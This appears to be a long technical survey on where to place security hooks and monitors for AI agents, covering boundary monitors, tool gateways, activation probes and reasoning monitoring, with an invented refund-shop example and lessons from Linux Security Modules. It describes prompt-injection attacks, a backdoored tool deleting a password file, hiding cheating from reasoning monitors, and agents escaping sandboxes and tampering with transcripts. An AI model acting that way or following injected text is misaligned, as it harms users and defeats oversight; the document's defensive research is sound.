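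| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 50.6% | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they occur | 7.1% | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The malicious tools are the best evidence for the boundary view. One of them, `validate_patch`, checked a software patch as advertised but also deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a file of group passwords. Neither the call nor its output revealed the deletion. The classifier that examined each tool call avoided most such attacks only because it refused so many harmless calls that the agent rarely reached the malicious one. AgentSentinel monitored system events but killed the process afterwards, and in 24 attacks all the damage had already happened.

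AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by $0.0036, or 38%. An average task involved 28,167 decisions, of which the arbiter made 7.8. When the researchers removed the arbiter and denied everything not on the allowlist, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks.

Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded with the full system in place were steps not clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Writing malicious code into the shell's startup file worked in 5 of 20 attempts because the arbiter received the file's name but not the text being written to it.

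The comparison warrants some caution because Joos and Pradel assembled the attacks, adapted some of the rival defenses to their agent, and tested only one agent. The arbiter's prompt also includes instructions to protect password files, SSH keys and credentials, which are among the attacks' targets.

### ContractWarden: limits that a person sets in advance

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does not use language models for enforcement. Its agent monitor uses the existing Linux Security Modules hooks, which Torvalds asked for in 2001. It attaches to them through eBPF, a facility for loading small, verified programs into a running kernel.

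Before a task starts, a person lists the files and folders that need protection. A model may suggest a setting for each, but the person makes every choice. The setting `allow` adds no restriction, and `deny` blocks access. With `no_egress`, a process may read the file but loses network access after doing so. A launcher then creates the task's process and keeps it paused until the kernel has all the rules. If any part of the setup fails, the task never starts.

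If a process under the network ban writes to a file, any process that then reads that file loses network access too. The ban also passes to child processes and through pipes and local sockets. The kernel checks again whenever a process sends data, so a process can't evade the ban by opening a connection before it reads the protected file.

The threat model assumes that the kernel, the privileged control software and the person's choices can be trusted, but that the agent, its inputs, its commands and the model's suggestions cannot. Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests of properties such as the spread of the network ban and ran each 30 times. All 570 runs passed, which shows that the mechanism works as designed on the paths the tests cover. The researchers leave realistic agent workloads to later work, so they report neither an attack success rate nor how many tasks an agent would still complete.

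On workloads that did little except open and read files, the monitor increased running time by 12 to 13% in a virtual machine and by 36 to 62% on a physical one. In the same tests, the system in *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces a broader range of policies in the kernel, increased it by 33 to 61% in the virtual machine and by 137 to 179% on the physical one.

The shop would have trouble using `no_egress` for customer records. Once the agent had read the order, it could no longer contact the payment provider, because the prototype must either allow all destinations or block them all. If the agent's model ran on a remote server, the agent would presumably lose access to that too.

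### The tool gateway

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and handles the tool calls directly, so it retains the tool names and arguments that are lost at the operating system and network levels. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes one such gateway, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). ARM is an MCP proxy that offers the agent the same tools as the real servers but checks each call before forwarding it.

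A call has to pass four sets of checks. The first blocks obvious dangers, such as paths to SSH keys, text that looks like a credential, or a tool whose input format has changed since its first use. The second examines the provenance of the data in the call. ARM records which results fed into which calls and gives each call the trust level of its least trusted source. If the agent reads an untrusted e-mail, has a formatting tool rewrite it and then sends the result, the final call still counts as untrusted. The third set limits certain arguments based on the tool's declared inputs, for instance by capping free-text fields at 100 characters. The fourth applies the operator's own rules.

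ARM also records refusals, because they can leak information. An agent that is not allowed to read a file might still infer from the refusal that the file exists, and then e-mail that fact to an attacker. ARM therefore blocks the next call after a refusal. At the shop, this could stop a correct refund of 60 euros right after ARM refused one of 600 euros.

The evidence is thin. ARM blocked all three attacks that Chinaei constructed, taking less than a millisecond per decision, while a simpler provenance check missed them all. Chinaei reports no false-alarm or task-completion rates. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites results for another MCP proxy, which removes forbidden tools from the list the agent receives. Agents made unauthorized calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5% when only the prompt forbade them, 4.0 to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and 0% with the proxy.

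All of this holds only for calls that reach the gateway. Chinaei states that complete mediation depends on routing every tool call through the proxy, "an operational assumption" that code alone cannot guarantee. Pirch and colleagues think the assumption is becoming less safe because current agents increasingly have built-in tools, whereas researchers used to expect agents to act almost entirely through MCP.

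The shop's script could likewise contact the payment provider without using MCP. To prevent that, the shop would need a network rule that blocks every route except the gateway. Joos and Pradel use such a rule for their web proxy, with the kernel letting a tool connect only to the proxy or to its own machine. The shop could also keep the payment credentials in the gateway, so that a direct request would fail even if it reached the provider.

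### The semantic gap

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a semantic gap between the level at which people express a policy and the level at which a monitor can enforce it. The shop's policy is about refunds and prices, while the kernel handles files, processes and connections. The table shows how a refund and a harmless lookup of an earlier payment might appear at each level.

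| Monitor's position | Refund | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Framework hook or MCP gateway | `refund(order=4471, amount_eur=600)` | `get_payment(order=4471)` |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | `POST /refunds`, with the amount in the body | `GET /payments/4471` |
| System calls | Connect to port 443, write encrypted data | Connect to port 443, write encrypted data |

A monitor at the system call level can't allow one and block the other, so it could only ban the payment provider altogether. Joos and Pradel's tests give some idea of how often a monitor errs when it lacks the details of a request. AgentSentinel had neither the web address nor the content of network requests, and in 100 network attacks it classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times. AgentBouncer, which uses a decrypting proxy, made that mistake twice.

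Files have a milder version of the problem. Lu and colleagues translate rules about reading and writing into rules about system calls. They note that Linux has near-duplicate calls, such as `open` and `openat`, and that `sendfile` reads from one place and writes to another in a single call. Security researchers were also debating the pitfalls of filtering system calls long before there were agents.

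Decryption gives the proxy some of the missing information, but not all of it. The proxy can read that the refund is for 600 euros, but the request does not contain the price of the lamp. *Kairos* acknowledges that a policy at the boundary can express only some of the rules that a policy about tools can, and that the second model has to handle the rest. Complete coverage can therefore mean relying more on a model's judgement, which an attacker can try to influence.

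### What the framework should pass down

The framework already sends AgentBouncer the tool's name, arguments and description, along with the model's stated reason for the call, at the start of each tool call. It also reports when the tool has finished. The arbiter combines this information with the user's task, so it can let an agent edit the shell's startup file when the task is to change a shell setting but refuse the same edit when the task is to update a README.

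The timing of these messages matters because a monitor can raise a false alarm when it judges an event against the details of an earlier tool call. This caused 29 of the 36 false alarms that AgentSentinel raised in the runs without attacks.

Provenance is harder to recover from outside the framework. Kairos has to infer where a value came from by comparing text, and its designers concede that labels carried through the framework would be more precise, although adding them means modifying the agent. Its benchmark adapter also needed each tool's effects to be declared reversible or irreversible. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that the platform has to classify effects this way because MCP standardizes how agents communicate with tools but guarantees nothing about what happens when a tool runs.

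For a boundary monitor to apply the shop's refund rule, then, a standard should have the framework send at least the following with each tool call:

- the user's task and the identity of the user;
- the tool's name, arguments and description, and whether its effects are reversible;
- the source of each important value in the arguments;
- an identifier for the process or connection that will carry out the call, with a signal when the call starts and another when it ends.

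The main fields of OWASP's tool-request event don't show where values came from or link the request to a process. Without that link, a kernel monitor can't reliably match a connection to the tool that opened it when several tools are running.

The framework could also pass down a decision based on this context. In *AgentKernel* (2026), an upper layer evaluates a tool call using the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs. From these it computes a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces on the tool and every process it starts. Information can flow upwards too. In *ActPlane*, the kernel monitor records which rule an action matched, and the agent's hooks relay this to the model. An agent that gets only a permission error may not know why its action failed.

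A boundary monitor that relies on this context can also be attacked through it. AgentBouncer's arbiter reads the task description, and attacks that could add text to it succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks. Kairos limits the harm by never letting the second model override a rule that forbids an effect. A standard could treat context from the framework the same way. An explanation from the agent might then help a deferred refund go through, but it could not lift the shop's ban on payments to unknown accounts.

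## The case for exposing the model's reasoning and internal activity

Suppose a fraudster e-mails the shop about a lamp that arrived undamaged. Hidden text in the e-mail tells the agent to skip its usual request for a photo of the damage, and the agent refunds 60 euros, the price of the lamp. A price cap would allow this refund, and so would a rule about which payment provider the agent may contact, because the fault lies in how the model reached its decision. The model's written reasoning might mention the hidden instruction. Even if it doesn't, the model's internal activity might show that it was following one.

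People who hold the third view want monitors to also receive the model's written reasoning and internal activity. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce before they answer or call a tool. Internal activity means activations, the numbers a model computes while producing each token (a word or part of a word). Activations never reach the agent framework, so a monitor that uses them needs hooks in the serving software, which runs the model and returns its output. The shop probably doesn't control that software, because it rents its model from a provider.

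### Language Model Security Modules

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) presents the most complete design for such hooks. Its system, LMSM, adapts the Linux Security Modules design to language model serving. Researchers already had many detectors that read activations, but each had its own code for connecting the detector to a user's request and acting on the result. LMSM provides shared code for both tasks, and detectors plug into it.

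The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to activations labelled as harmful or harmless. It rescales a list of activations *z*, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant: *m* = *w* · *z* + *b*. The larger *m* is, the more the activations resemble the harmful examples. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are detectors that rewrite the activations as a combination of many thousands of features, many of which each respond to a single concept.

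A request passes through LMSM as follows:

1. The operator, meaning whoever runs the serving software, installs the detectors and a policy before any requests arrive. If the software can't capture the activations the policy needs, LMSM refuses to start.
2. As the model processes the request, LMSM copies the activations at a chosen point. In the tests this was in layer 24 of one model and after layer 22 of another.
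3. The detector converts them into named numbers, such as the probe's *m*.
4. Rules compare these numbers with thresholds, either once, after 64 generated tokens, or after every token. A rule can refuse the request or stop the model, but it can't grant permission or cancel another rule.
5. A gate holds the text until the required evaluations have finished. It then releases the text, replaces it with a fixed refusal, or releases nothing further.

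LMSM takes several of these choices directly from LSM, including rules that can only restrict. It keeps a detector's running results with each request, much as the kernel keeps security fields on its objects. Its hook placement also follows LSM, whose designers put hooks deep in the kernel because a check at the system call boundary can miss the context of a decision. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about filters that read only a model's text.

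Serving software can skip a detector without causing an error when it processes many users' requests in one batch, replays recorded operations without running the ordinary program code, or reuses earlier results. This problem has no close parallel in the kernel, where a hook runs because it lies on the code path it guards. To catch skipped detectors, LMSM stores a step number with each set of captured activations and compares it with the expected number. It records one of three outcomes for every request. "Completed" means that all the declared evaluations ran. "Not reached" means that the text ended before an evaluation was due, and the policy determines what happens then. "Execution failed" means that something was missing, and the user gets the fixed refusal.

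### How LMSM performed

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether LMSM applied its policies correctly. In 37,488 runs with requests constantly joining and leaving the batch, no detector result or decision reached the wrong request. They also removed captured activations from 416 requests, and LMSM refused all of them. When they instead tied the results to positions in the batch and stopped clearing them between requests, the version that evaluates every token released 878 responses it had previously refused, even though the detectors and rules were the same.

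They then measured how much harmful text the probes stopped on Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. The first three columns show how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded on three sets of harmful requests. The last column shows how often the system refused harmless requests.

| Policy | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | False refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
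| No enforcement | 39.4% | 6.6% | 43.2% | 0.8% |
| One check, after 64 tokens | 3.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| A check after every token | 5.5% | 2.3% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

On HarmBench prompts about behaviors that played no part in development, the single check reduced the success rate from 36.2% to 2.2%, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the probes to the test. The absolute numbers depend on the grader, though. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of responses harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with it.

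Zhang and colleagues also compared the single check with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters finished text. As scored by a third model, the probes let through harmful answers to 1.7% of HarmBench prompts and the filter to 3.3%. Using both reduced this to 0.5%, so each evidently catches some harmful answers that the other misses. With the usual optimizations on, the serving software kept at least 96% of its normal speed while running the probes, whereas a conventional hook written in Python cut it to between 35% and 49%.

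The tests covered only single questions and answers, without the tool results, retrieved documents or conversation history where an agent encounters injected instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a probe for drift away from the user's task could stop an agent's response before it reaches the tools. A tool call leaves the model as text, so the gate could hold it like any other output. However, a short call such as the shop's refund might end before token 64, and the operator would then need to check every token or refuse calls that end too early. The current version also can't split a model across several processors in the usual ways, as providers generally do to serve their largest models.

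Zhang and colleagues concede that detectors differ from Linux kernel hooks in a more basic way. A kernel hook receives the operation itself, such as a request to open a particular file, while a detector reports "only a statistical signal about the computation". At the shop, a tool hook could report a refund of 60 euros on order 4471. A probe could report that the activations scored above a threshold on "following outside instructions", which might be a false alarm and doesn't identify the instruction. They also leave open how well the detectors withstand inputs designed to evade them, and earlier research has shown that detectors can be evaded this way.

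### What written reasoning reveals, and who can read it

Written reasoning is easier to use than internal activity because it puts into words what the model is considering. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for reward hacking in the reasoning of another, OpenAI's o3-mini, during programming tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

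A July 2026 incident also supports exposing agents' reasoning. Agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that its reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its assessment at least suggests that the agents' reasoning contained warning signs.

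In the same incident, the agents looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. A monitor should therefore get the reasoning directly from the serving software, before the agent can change it.

OWASP's draft standard has a `reasoning` field for this text, but the examples contain only a sentence or two, and it's unclear from them whether the field should hold the model's full reasoning, a summary, or an explanation written for the monitor. The difference matters because the main American providers have been unwilling to share the full text. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model. During 2025, Google and Anthropic also moved to summaries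 for their leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, returned the full reasoning of its R1 model, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its reasoning and activations.

A summary may leave out the one sentence that a safety monitor needs. If the shop's monitor receives "I checked the order and issued the refund", it can't detect whether the original reasoning also mentioned skipping the photo.

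Outside researchers get little more. Gerson and Aditya studied why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at simple games. Without access to the weights, they had to rely mainly on changing the game and rerunning the model's moves. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face incident and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could not query the main model involved, and Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report.

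### Reasoning under pressure

Even the full text is useful only while models continue to write down what matters. Google found by accident that training can change this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention, which a monitor relying on such mentions would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

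This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake, because stronger models can reason more internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

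Lindsey treats this as a reason to read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an Anthropic method that turns them into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

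Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers were also cautious a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and judge that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long agentic tasks. A standard could reasonably let a score from activations trigger a closer check of a refund, but it would be premature to let a low score replace the other checks.

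### The providers' objections

The providers clearly think this information is worth having, though they object to sharing it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's conduct, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

Some reasons for withholding a model's reasoning and activations are commercial. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. A rival can train its own model on another model's full reasoning to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Activations are even more sensitive because they expose how the model itself works.

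LMSM suggests a way to avoid much of this, although Zhang and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Its rules need only a few named numbers from each detector, so a provider could run the detector on its own machines and send the shop's monitor the score, the threshold and the record of whether the evaluation ran, without releasing any reasoning or activations. The shop would then have to trust the provider's detector, and an attacker with access to the scores could try inputs until one stayed below the threshold. Sending only "above" or "below" would give the attacker less information.

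Independent testers could address the problem of trust. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims such as "monitors cover every internal deployment" and "monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue". Apollo Research, a safety organization, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal concerns companies' internal use of their models, but evaluators could examine the detectors that produce a customer's scores in the same way.

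The other objection is about safety. In 2024 OpenAI argued that reasoning is worth monitoring only if the company doesn't train the model to make it look acceptable, and that it therefore did not want to show users the unedited text. If customers could read everything, they would complain about what they found, and the company would be under pressure to clean it up. Google's accident shows that the danger is real, but it came from penalizing the reasoning, and a monitor can read reasoning without penalizing it. The risk arises when providers later train on the monitor's verdicts. A standard could require them to keep verdicts based on reasoning out of training, though customers couldn't easily check that they had complied.

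## Where the hooks must go

Linux developers had to choose between boundary and interior hooks in 2001, when work on LSM began. The easy option was to check every request at the system call boundary, because a kernel module could take over the system call table without any change to the kernel's own code. Several security tools already worked this way. The LSM developers instead put their hooks deep inside the kernel, next to the objects that programs want to use. Their reasons also apply to agents, but don't entirely favor either side.

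### Checking one thing and using another

Suppose a program asks to open `/tmp/report`. At the system call boundary, this path is only text, and the kernel still has to find the file. It may have to follow symbolic links, which redirect one file name to another. A monitor at the boundary has to follow the links before it can apply a rule about the file, and then the kernel follows them again. If another program changes a link in between, the kernel opens a different file from the one the monitor approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

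An LSM hook runs after the kernel has found the file and just before the kernel uses it, so the module checks the same object that the kernel will open. Wright and colleagues also considered placing the check where the kernel accesses the physical disk, but by that point the kernel has discarded the path name, which a policy may need. The kernel has the full context of the request only between finding the file and accessing the disk.

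Small differences in position matter even there. LSM has a hook in Linux's existing general function for checking file permissions, but that function doesn't receive the name of a file that a program wants to create, or the exact type of operation. Wright and colleagues therefore added more hooks to the individual operations, such as creating a directory.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of Janus, a tool that confined programs by checking their system calls. Janus kept its own record of the type of each network socket (a program's endpoint for communication). It missed a system call that lets a program make one socket's number refer to another socket, so the record could become wrong and Janus could approve something its policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had read it, but nobody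 noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. The fix was to get the information from the kernel instead of keeping a copy.

Garfinkel also found that programs could reach resources by indirect routes. A program that isn't allowed to open any files can still create one by crashing, because the system may save its memory to disk. It can also receive an already open file from another program. A monitor that checks only the calls that open files misses both routes.

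A wrapper, which is code that runs before and after a system call, resembles Anderson's reference monitor because every call passes through it. But the wrapper and the kernel may each read the call's arguments from memory that the program can still change, so the arguments can change between the two reads. Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, examined 23 wrappers supplied with one toolkit and found that 16 had at least one flaw of this general kind. Some of the flaws affected logs instead of permissions, so the log could show one command while the kernel ran another.

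Neither researcher concluded that checks at the boundary are useless. Later versions of Janus copied the arguments into protected memory before checking them. Watson preferred checks built into the kernel, which can lock an object while the check runs, but conceded that this doesn't eliminate every race. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new design for intercepting system calls.

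Agent frameworks have one advantage here because a tool call arrives as a single complete message. Watson discusses a similar design for kernels, in which all the arguments arrive together so that the monitor and the kernel can read the same values. The meaning of those values may still change before the kernel uses them.

A framework can easily lose this advantage by changing a call after the monitor has approved it, for example by filling in default arguments, resolving a tool's alias or applying another hook's changes. A standard should put the deciding hook after all such processing and require the framework to pass the approved values to the tool unchanged.

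Changes in meaning are harder to handle. Suppose the shop's monitor approves a refund of 60 euros on order 4471 because nobody has refunded that order yet. While the call waits, an employee refunds the order by hand, and the customer gets the money twice. The longer a monitor holds a refund, the more likely this becomes. The framework can't prevent it, because the order record is in the shop's database, but the refund service can lock the record, check it and then pay. By LSM's reasoning, this check would therefore belong in the refund service, rather than inside the agent loop or at the system call boundary.

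### No obvious chokepoint

LSM's developers paid for this precision by giving up a convenient place to check everything. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, describe the problem with three kinds of operation:

- *Security-sensitive operations* are all those that affect the security of the system. In a kernel, these include reading or changing a single field in the record that describes a file.
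- *Controlled operations* are a smaller set of security-sensitive operations that a program has to go through to reach all the others. If hooks cover these, they cover everything.
- *Policy operations* are the ones that people use when they write rules, such as "read a file".

At the system call boundary, a system call can serve as both the controlled operation and the policy operation, but inside the kernel the two differ. For example, a program opens a file for writing with one system call, but LSM checks whether it may search each directory, follow any link and finally write to the file. Any kernel function might touch sensitive data, and Edwards and colleagues found "no obvious analogue" of the system call interface inside the kernel. This makes it much harder to establish that the hooks cover every path, so Edwards and colleagues built tools to look for gaps.

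In the shop, "refund" is a policy operation, and the security-sensitive operations include the payment and the change to the order record. The controlled operation depends on how the agent acts. For tool calls, the framework has a natural chokepoint just before it runs the tool, whereas the interior of the kernel has none. Once the shop's script starts, its actions don't pass through the framework's chokepoint.

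### Finding hook locations automatically

Choosing hooks by hand took years for programs such as the X server, so researchers tried to automate the work. *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) presents a tool called TAHOE and demonstrates it with SELinux. TAHOE takes a kernel without hooks and a security module that already contains the checks. It infers which operations each check authorizes and which operations each kernel function performs, then matches the two.

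TAHOE helps only after someone has designed the checks. Muthukumaran and colleagues wanted a method that could also identify what needs checking. They observed that a server manages objects for many clients, and that a client's request influences the server in two ways. It can determine which object the server picks, and it can determine what the server does with that object. Both choices need authorization. Their tool looks for these choices in the server's source code:

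1. A programmer marks where requests enter the program. The tool then finds every variable whose value depends on a request.
2. The tool finds places where the program uses such a variable to pick an object from a collection, such as a window from a list of windows. It treats the chosen objects as security-sensitive, along with any global variable that a request can change.
3. It finds the branches where a request determines which code runs next. Each branch is an operation that the client can choose.
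4. It keeps the operations that access a security-sensitive object and assigns a hook to each. It then removes unnecessary hooks. If all branches after a decision make the same accesses, one hook before the decision can replace them. If an earlier hook on every path has already authorized an access, the later hook can go.

One X server function changes a property of a window, such as its title. The request selects the window and the property, and determines whether the function adds a new property, replaces an existing one or appends to it. All three operations write the property's data and size, so one hook before the function branches covers those writes. Adding a property also writes its name and format, and replacing one also writes its format, so these two branches need their own hooks.

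The researchers ran the tool on one module each of the X server and the PostgreSQL database. Developers had already placed hooks in both programs by hand.

| | X server | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that depend on requests | 2,975 of 7,795 | 5,100 of 12,350 |
| Operations that clients can choose | 4,760 | 5,063 |
| Security-sensitive operations | 1,382 | 1,378 |
| Hooks left after step 4 | 532 | 579 |
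| Hooks placed by hand | 201 | 325 |
| Manual hooks that the tool did not match | 7 | 0 |
| Running time | 10 minutes | 54 minutes |

This is a good result for a method with no built-in knowledge of windows or databases. In three of the seven unmatched cases, the manual hook guarded an object that the server fetched but didn't access, so the hook may have been unnecessary. In three others, the client requested an operation on everything in a collection, so it didn't choose a particular object. The last involved reading a global variable, which the programmer would have had to mark.

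The comparison can't show that the 532 hooks are complete, because the developers' own hooks may also have had gaps. The tool doesn't track when two names refer to the same memory, so it could miss some dependencies. It also needs descriptions of how the program looks up objects, and the researchers had to write special ones for PostgreSQL.

### Few hooks or precise rules

The tool placed more than twice as many hooks in the X server as the developers had. A single hook where the server fetches a window could cover every later operation on that window. But the security module would then have to allow or deny access without information about which operation the client would perform. A client that only needed to read the window's title would need permission to change it too. This breaks the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

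Separate hooks solve this, but they add code to maintain and make policies longer, since each hook may need its own rule. One manual hook in the X server corresponded to 56 automatic ones. Of these, 43 came from two functions in which the request specifies which of more than 20 drawing settings to change. Few administrators would want a separate rule for each setting. More than half of the manual hooks, however, corresponded to only one to three automatic hooks each.

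Source code alone can't determine the right number of hooks, because it doesn't show which policies people will want. In *Producing Hook Placements to Enforce Expected Access Control Policies* (2015), the programmer supplies constraints that describe the desired policies, and an algorithm computes the smallest set of hooks that can enforce them. In the experiments, this reduced programmers' effort by up to 58% and the amount of policy they had to write by up to 30%. The method also addresses the risk that programmers trying to save work will remove hooks that useful policies need.

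Removing too many hooks from a standard is a worse mistake than keeping too many, because the shop can ignore a hook it doesn't need but can't add a missing one. Unused hooks can also add little overhead. Wright and colleagues found that compiling the Linux kernel took at most 0.3% longer on a system with LSM and its default module than on one without LSM. A web server lost about 5 to 7% of its connection rate, mostly because of hooks in the network code. The overhead should matter even less for agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model.

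Precise rules don't always need more hook locations. A single hook before every tool call can allow lookups and cap refunds if the framework sends it the call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

### Refused requests and audit logs

LSM's hooks don't run for requests that the kernel's own checks have already refused. Wright and colleagues explain that calling the security module for every request would have required a copy of the hook at every point where a system call could fail. They accepted this limitation to keep their kernel changes small.

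This is acceptable for authorization, because a refused request does no harm, but it is a problem for auditing, which should record every attempt. If a program tries to open a hundred private files and ordinary permission checks block each attempt, the module may have no record of any of them. Modules can log their own decisions, and other tools can log system calls at the boundary, but LSM's access hooks can't provide a complete audit log.

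Refusals may be even more informative with agents, because a model may try another method when one fails, as Gemini CLI did when it tried the shell after a blocked write. A record of the first refusal would have been good reason for a monitor to examine the next shell command closely.

Suppose the shop's framework rejects refunds over 500 euros before it calls any monitor. Hidden text in an e-mail leads the agent to try refunds of 600, 550 and then 490 euros. The monitor receives only the last call, which looks like a first attempt. The Azure agent has a similar gap when an earlier hook denies a call.

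A standard should therefore separate the two jobs. One hook should request a verdict on calls that are about to run. A separate message, for which the framework doesn't have to await an answer, should report every attempted call, including those that the framework or another monitor refused. For refused calls, it should give the reason and the component that refused them. For calls that run, it should contain the final arguments, since Watson's results show that an earlier log entry may not match what happened.

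### Ten hooks that track where data came from

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, propose a set of hooks for agents that run continuously on their owner's computer, such as OpenClaw. They address attacks that enter through one channel and take effect much later through another. In their main example, an attacker's e-mail recommends a "daily health-check" and includes a web address. The agent saves this as a note. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the e-mail, and the agent schedules a daily job that sends its output to the attacker.

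OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but that restriction doesn't stop the attack because the owner did ask for a job. Warning the model was not enough either. When Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the saved note with OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content, it produced a valid request to schedule the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version of the test, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These are small tests of a single unnamed model, but they support putting the check outside the model.

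The design has five hooks that record where data came from and five that decide whether an action may proceed.

| Hook | When it runs | Role |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | A message arrives from outside | Records its source |
| H2 | The agent writes to memory | Records the sources of the entry |
| H3 | The agent retrieves a memory | Adds its sources to those of the next action |
| H4 | Someone creates or changes a skill, plugin or MCP server | Records its sources |
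| H5 | The agent loads a skill, plugin or MCP server | Registers its contents as an influence |
| H6 | The model has produced a tool call | Decides; also records the sources of the call |
| H7 | Before a shell command | Decides |
| H8 | Before a file write outside the temporary area | Decides |
| H9 | Before a change to scheduled jobs | Decides |
| H10 | Before a network request or outgoing message | Decides |

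Each piece of data *b* has a set of sources, *P*(*b*). When the agent derives a new piece *c* from several others, *c* inherits all their sources:

*P*(*c*) = *P*(*b*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *P*(*b*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*b*<sub>n</sub>)

The same applies to text that the model writes. If the attacker's e-mail contributed to a note and the model rewords the note in a tool call, the e-mail is still among the call's sources. A deciding hook allows an action only if every source is in the set *T* of trusted sources (*P*(*action*) ⊆ *T*) or the owner has approved that exact action through a separate device. If the framework can't establish all the sources, the hook blocks the action.

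The owner's approval also guards against an action changing between check and use. Each approval is valid once, for a fingerprint of the action's type, inputs, arguments and target. The framework computes the fingerprint after filling in defaults and putting the action into its final form, so an approval for one web address can't authorize another.

Maloyan and Namiot require a decision for any action whose effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session or changes something that another person or program will later read. Saving a note to memory should qualify under this rule, but their list of actions that need a decision doesn't include it, and H2 only records sources. OWASP's draft, by contrast, lets a monitor refuse the write.

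The design is also very strict, because an action inherits the sources of everything in the model's input. The shop's agent begins each case with an e-mail from a stranger, so every refund, even a correct one, would need the owner's approval unless the shop decided to trust its customers' e-mails. Kairos is less strict because it traces only the values that steer an effect. Maloyan and Namiot plan to measure how much their design interferes with ordinary work but have no results yet.

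So far, Maloyan and Namiot have connected five of the hooks (H1, H2, H3, H6 and H9) to a simplified version of OpenClaw's scheduling code. In their tests, these hooks block the example attack and allow a job that comes only from the owner. They also prove that no action from an untrusted source can run without approval, assuming that every relevant read and write passes through one of the ten hooks. A skill that makes system calls directly would break this assumption, so they require a sandbox around the agent. Even this design, which sits mostly inside the framework, therefore depends on a boundary beneath it.

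### An exercise: the choice rule at the shop

Muthukumaran and colleagues designed their rule for servers written in C. The following exercise applies it by hand to the invented shop, so the resulting hook points are an illustration and not a research result. The customer replaces the client and the e-mail replaces the request.

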